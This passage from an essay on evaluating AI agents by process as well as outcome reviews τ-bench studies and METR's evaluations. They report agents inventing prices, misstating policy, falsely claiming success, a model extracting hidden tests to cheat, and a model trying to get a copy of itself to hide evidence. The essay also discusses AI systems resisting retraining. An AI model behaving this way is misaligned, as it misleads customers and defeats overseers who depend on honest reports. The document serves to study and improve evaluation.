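Grietzer suggests that engineers could train an agent on ratings of each action's honesty or kindness, probably from a language model, with a ceiling on the total reward. He would expect this to work under certain conditions. The ratings must pick out something that the agent can extend to new cases. Honest actions must usually build up what the agent needs for further honest actions, as when an aspiring actor starts in a regional theatre and gets better parts by acting well, instead of first becoming President of the United States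 to have his pick of directors. There must also be a way to become more capable without becoming less honest. A kind engineering manager, for example, can go on learning techniques that are both kind and effective, even if the most effective manager is perhaps a ruthless one. Finally, the trained model should provide the basis for a better judge of honesty, so that engineers can repeat the process.

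Experiments would have to settle whether honesty meets these conditions in training, and Grietzer reports none. The third condition is the most doubtful for an assistant judged by how many signatures it collects. If frank and misleading assistants both improve with practice, but the misleading ones keep collecting more signatures, a firm that pays for signatures will prefer the misleading ones.

*Aligning to Virtues* recommends a similar target but gives no decision rule or training procedure. It compares virtues with three alternatives. An AI system with values about how the world should be has an incentive to acquire power to realise them. One that follows rules is safer but inflexible, and one that obeys its user will harm other people if he asks it to, so the homeowner's brother could order it to make a threat. A system with the virtue of honesty would try to make sure that people understood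 it. Of the four targets, only virtues deal easily with the night shift, because an honest and considerate assistant would see that the neighbour was too tired to follow the plan and would come back on Saturday.

The essay concedes that virtues leave a system more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. Several readers pressed the point in the comments. One asked to whom the system should be kind, and to what it owes its duty. Another thought that people agree about the names of the virtues and disagree enormously about how to apply them. (A third observed that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to take this approach already in the document that sets out their intended character.)

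The same critic asked whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was unshakably honest and fair but did not think hard about consequences. He argued that what people care about there is whether planes crash. Someone replied that a superintelligent machine with the sole objective of preventing crashes would destroy all the planes, which the critic dismissed as a caricature. Both descriptions are caricatures, since an honest regulator can study accident statistics and a calculating one can value air travel. But the critic's example suits his argument, because one can count crashes without knowing how the regulator prevented them. The end is therefore largely external, and results are a good guide to success. The homeowner cannot count agreements without knowing how they were obtained, because the forms look alike.

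The two proposals also differ about correction. *Aligning to Virtues* lists as an advantage that a virtuous system may keep its values when people try to train it to do harm. But a system that has learned a slightly wrong virtue, such as a possessive kind of loyalty, could resist its own engineers in the same way. Grietzer instead includes corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, among the qualities an agent should promote by its own example. Suppose an assistant expects that refusing a correction today would lead it to accept more corrections later. With limits of 10 and 3, refusing would score at most 1 + 3 = 4. Accepting would score at least 9, even if the correction made the assistant less willing to accept others later.

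## How to evaluate an agent when the means matter

Outcome-only evaluation grades an assistant by the final state alone, which assumes that equal final states deserve equal scores. This is right for a sorted list, which is equally good whichever program produced it, but wrong for the neighbour's agreement, since a forged form can look the same as a genuine one. Process evaluation grades the assistant by how it reached the final state, usually from a record of what it did and said.

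### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents get full marks for a result after going wrong along the way. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which an AI agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and can look up and change the company's records. The agent has a policy document with rules on matters such as fares and refunds. The benchmark scores an attempt mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task.

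Their method evaluates each attempt along four axes. Utility is whether the agent completed the task by the benchmark's standard. Efficiency is how much time, text and tool use this took. Interaction quality is how the agent treated the customer, including whether it respected his stated wishes and answered his questions. Procedural integrity is whether the agent followed the rules and told the truth.

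To assess integrity, GPT-5 acted as a judge, with access to the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. It checked the agent's actions against the policy, the agent's statements about the policy against the policy itself, its claims about what it did against what it did, and the facts it reported against the data it retrieved. An agent that retrieves a fare of $200 but tells the customer $150 fails the last check. A success counts as clean only if the agent passes these four checks and the two about the customer's wishes and questions. Cao and colleagues call any other success a corrupt success.

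In one airline case, Mistral made up a price of $69 for a better cabin, and the customer agreed to pay it from his gift card. Mistral then charged him $209. The attempt earned full marks because the final booking matched the expected one, even though the customer had never agreed to pay $209.

| Model and domain | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded cleanly | Share of successes that were corrupt |
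|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, summarises the finding as procedural violations in 27–78 per cent of reported successes. This matches the figures in the table, where the range runs from the most careful model to the least careful and is not a margin of error around a single rate. Much of the gap comes from what the models told customers. In airline tasks, Mistral passed the check on reported facts in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5. Kimi's most common fault was misstating the policy, for example by inventing a 48-hour period for free cancellation.

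The rates also depend on how strict the test is. Suppose an agent passes each of six checks 95 per cent of the time, and its failures are unrelated. It will pass all six 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, of the time, so about a quarter of its attempts will contain a violation. A minor baggage error disqualifies an attempt just as tripling the agreed price does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

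They also call corrupt success the dominant failure mode, but their figures don't fully support this. Corrupt successes were more common than outright failures only for Mistral in retail (52 per cent of attempts against 32 per cent). For GPT-5 in retail, the two were equal at 21 per cent. The change in ranking is better supported. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi completed more of them cleanly, so a shop that looked only at final states would choose the model that misled more customers.

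Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline rate only from 27 to 25 per cent. The check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, though. GPT-5 judged its own attempts as well as those of the other two models, and it came out best, so any leniency towards itself would have gone unnoticed.

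### Claiming a result that does not exist

An assistant could also tell the homeowner that her neighbour has signed when no form exists. Advani calls this false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task but the final state shows that it has not. In a corrupt success, the final state is correct but the agent reached it in the wrong way, so no attempt can be both. Outcome-only evaluation detects false success as long as somebody checks the final state. A company that relies on the agent's own report can miss it, because a customer who is told that his refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

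Advani examined 1,730 failed attempts by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent claimed success in 616 of them (36 per cent) and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753; the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures claimed as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks such as email and payments, the share was 76 per cent, excluding agents that always report success and attempts that ended without a report.

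False successes made up at least 45 per cent of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani warns that one such domain, with 15 false successes, is too little to show that checking made the difference. Still, the homeowner can easily telephone her neighbour and ask whether he agreed. This would expose an invented or forged signature, though a neighbour who is afraid of her brother might still say that he had agreed.

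### One model, three scores

How evaluators treat cheating can change a model's measured ability by more than a factor of 20. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the work would take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR's researchers fit a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses 50 per cent.

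In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

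| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

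Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as success. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure assumes that the task was to solve the problem within the rules, so a model that copies the answer hasn't succeeded, just as MacIntyre's child doesn't win at chess by cheating. An evaluator who counts it as success assumes that the task was to get the submission accepted by any route. An evaluator who discards those attempts wants to know what the model could do if it worked as instructed, and assumes that an attempt in which it cheated doesn't reveal this.

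An evaluator who worries about models breaking into systems has a reason to count the exploits as abilities. Someone who wants working software has no such reason, but she may not need to watch how the model wrote it either. Suppose the task is to write a sorting program and the hidden tests are three lists. A model that finds the tests can submit a program that prints the three right answers but cannot sort a fourth list. The end, a program that sorts, is external, and the tests are only evidence that the model has achieved it. Trying the program on new lists would expose the failure.

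Suppose the model copies a working sorting program that it was instructed not to use. Testing the program on new lists would not reveal the copying. The copy would satisfy a customer who needs her names sorted, but not an examiner who set the task to find out whether the model could write such a program itself. Writing the program is internal to the examiner's end, so she has to look at how the model produced it.

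Discarding attempts in which a model cheated can overstate its ability. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, too many of the remaining attempts will be ones it found easy. Counting all cheating as failure can understate its ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. In Sol's case, discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

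*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it easier to place a strong model on the scale, but evaluators still have to decide how to treat attempts that break the rules.

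The open-ended tasks are closer to the homeowner's errand than the earlier ones were. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's statement that a computer could score all of its original tasks automatically and that none involved interacting with other autonomous agents. A neighbour's agreement differs on both counts, since it depends on another person's decision and no program can tell from the form whether it was given. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people may disagree about whether someone has done a real job well, even after it is finished.

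### Difficulties in grading the process

A record of what an agent did often omits why it did it. Suppose the log shows that the assistant visited the neighbour at eight in the morning, just after his night shift. It may have chosen that time because he would be at home or because he would be too tired to read the plan. Cao and colleagues accept that their method cannot detect bad reasoning behind good behaviour, and suggest recording the model's reasoning as well. But written reasoning can mislead too. In Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes, Advani found reasoning that explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

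Graders also make mistakes, and how often their flags are right depends on how common violations are. Suppose a grader correctly classifies 90 per cent of honest attempts and 90 per cent of dishonest ones. If 270 of 1,000 attempts are dishonest, it will flag 243 of those and 73 honest ones, so 77 per cent of its flags will be right. If only 20 are dishonest, it will flag 18 of those and 98 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in six will be right, and a homeowner whose assistant is rarely dishonest would soon stop reading the warnings.

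Language models can be much worse graders than that. Advani asked five of them, with various instructions, to distinguish false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as true. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of the transcripts scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged the tenth of attempts it rated most suspicious, the classifier caught 72 per cent of the false successes and the best language model caught 13 per cent, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. These findings are another reason to suspect that the judge Cao and colleagues used on τ-bench missed some violations, but they do not refute the τ-bench results, because that judge had a different job and people confirmed most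 of what it flagged.

A strict standard can also penalise a legitimate solution that nobody foresaw. In one τ-bench task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy does not let her cancel. GPT-5 refused to cancel or change it, then found her a new flight for $186, which she accepted. The policy allowed GPT-5 to book the flight, but doing so would have lost it the marks, because the task's designer expected the database to stay the same. The attempt earned full marks only because the simulated conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. The outcome test was at fault here, but a process grader who compares an agent's steps with a fixed list would make the same mistake. For example, if the homeowner's grader requires a letter and then a telephone call, an assistant that settles everything in one good conversation would fail.

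Listing excluded means leaves more room for new solutions, including bad ones that nobody thought to list. The grader therefore also needs a general question, such as whether the neighbour understood the plan and was free to refuse it. Such questions are harder to answer consistently than whether the assistant made a threat. Cao and colleagues also note that their two checks against company policy can't be applied where a company has no written policy, and that their method doesn't cover unwritten professional standards even where a written policy exists.

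Finally, an agent can learn to look compliant. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the language models and the classifiers changed about 20 to 25 per cent of their verdicts, even though nobody had trained an agent to fool them. If engineers use the same verdicts in training, as in process supervision, they reward the agent for finding wording that the grader scores highly.

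This makes a falling rate of detected cheating hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the start-up Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers may have largely solved the problem in Astra. But METR, writing about Sol, said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents and had not trained Sol's written reasoning to look innocent, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

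### Deciding which tasks need process evaluation

Since process evaluation is expensive and fallible, it makes sense to use it only where the result alone is not enough. The test for internal relations can be turned into a short procedure:

1. Describe the desired result without saying how the agent should reach it, for example "a form with the neighbour's signature on it".
2. Imagine the worst way of producing exactly that result. Ask whether the person who set the task would then have what she wanted.
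3. If she would, grade the result, and score any damage separately, such as the fire risk from heating a room with an open oven.
4. If she would not, ask whether a fuller check of the result would reveal the problem. New lists expose a program that only prints memorised answers, and a telephone call exposes a forgery.
5. If no such check is enough, grade the process. Before the first attempt, write down what the end requires and what it excludes, and give no credit for a result that violates either. Leave every other route open.
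6. Have people inspect a sample of the attempts that passed as well as those the grader flagged. Where they disagree about what counts as a violation, report the score under each rule, as METR did.

The airline tasks need a mixture of these checks. If the company records the price the customer accepted, a program can compare $69 with $209 without reading the conversation. Another customer's case is harder to catch. Kimi told him that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., and he received the booking he had asked for at the right price. To discover that he chose it on false information, someone has to compare what Kimi told him with the timetable.
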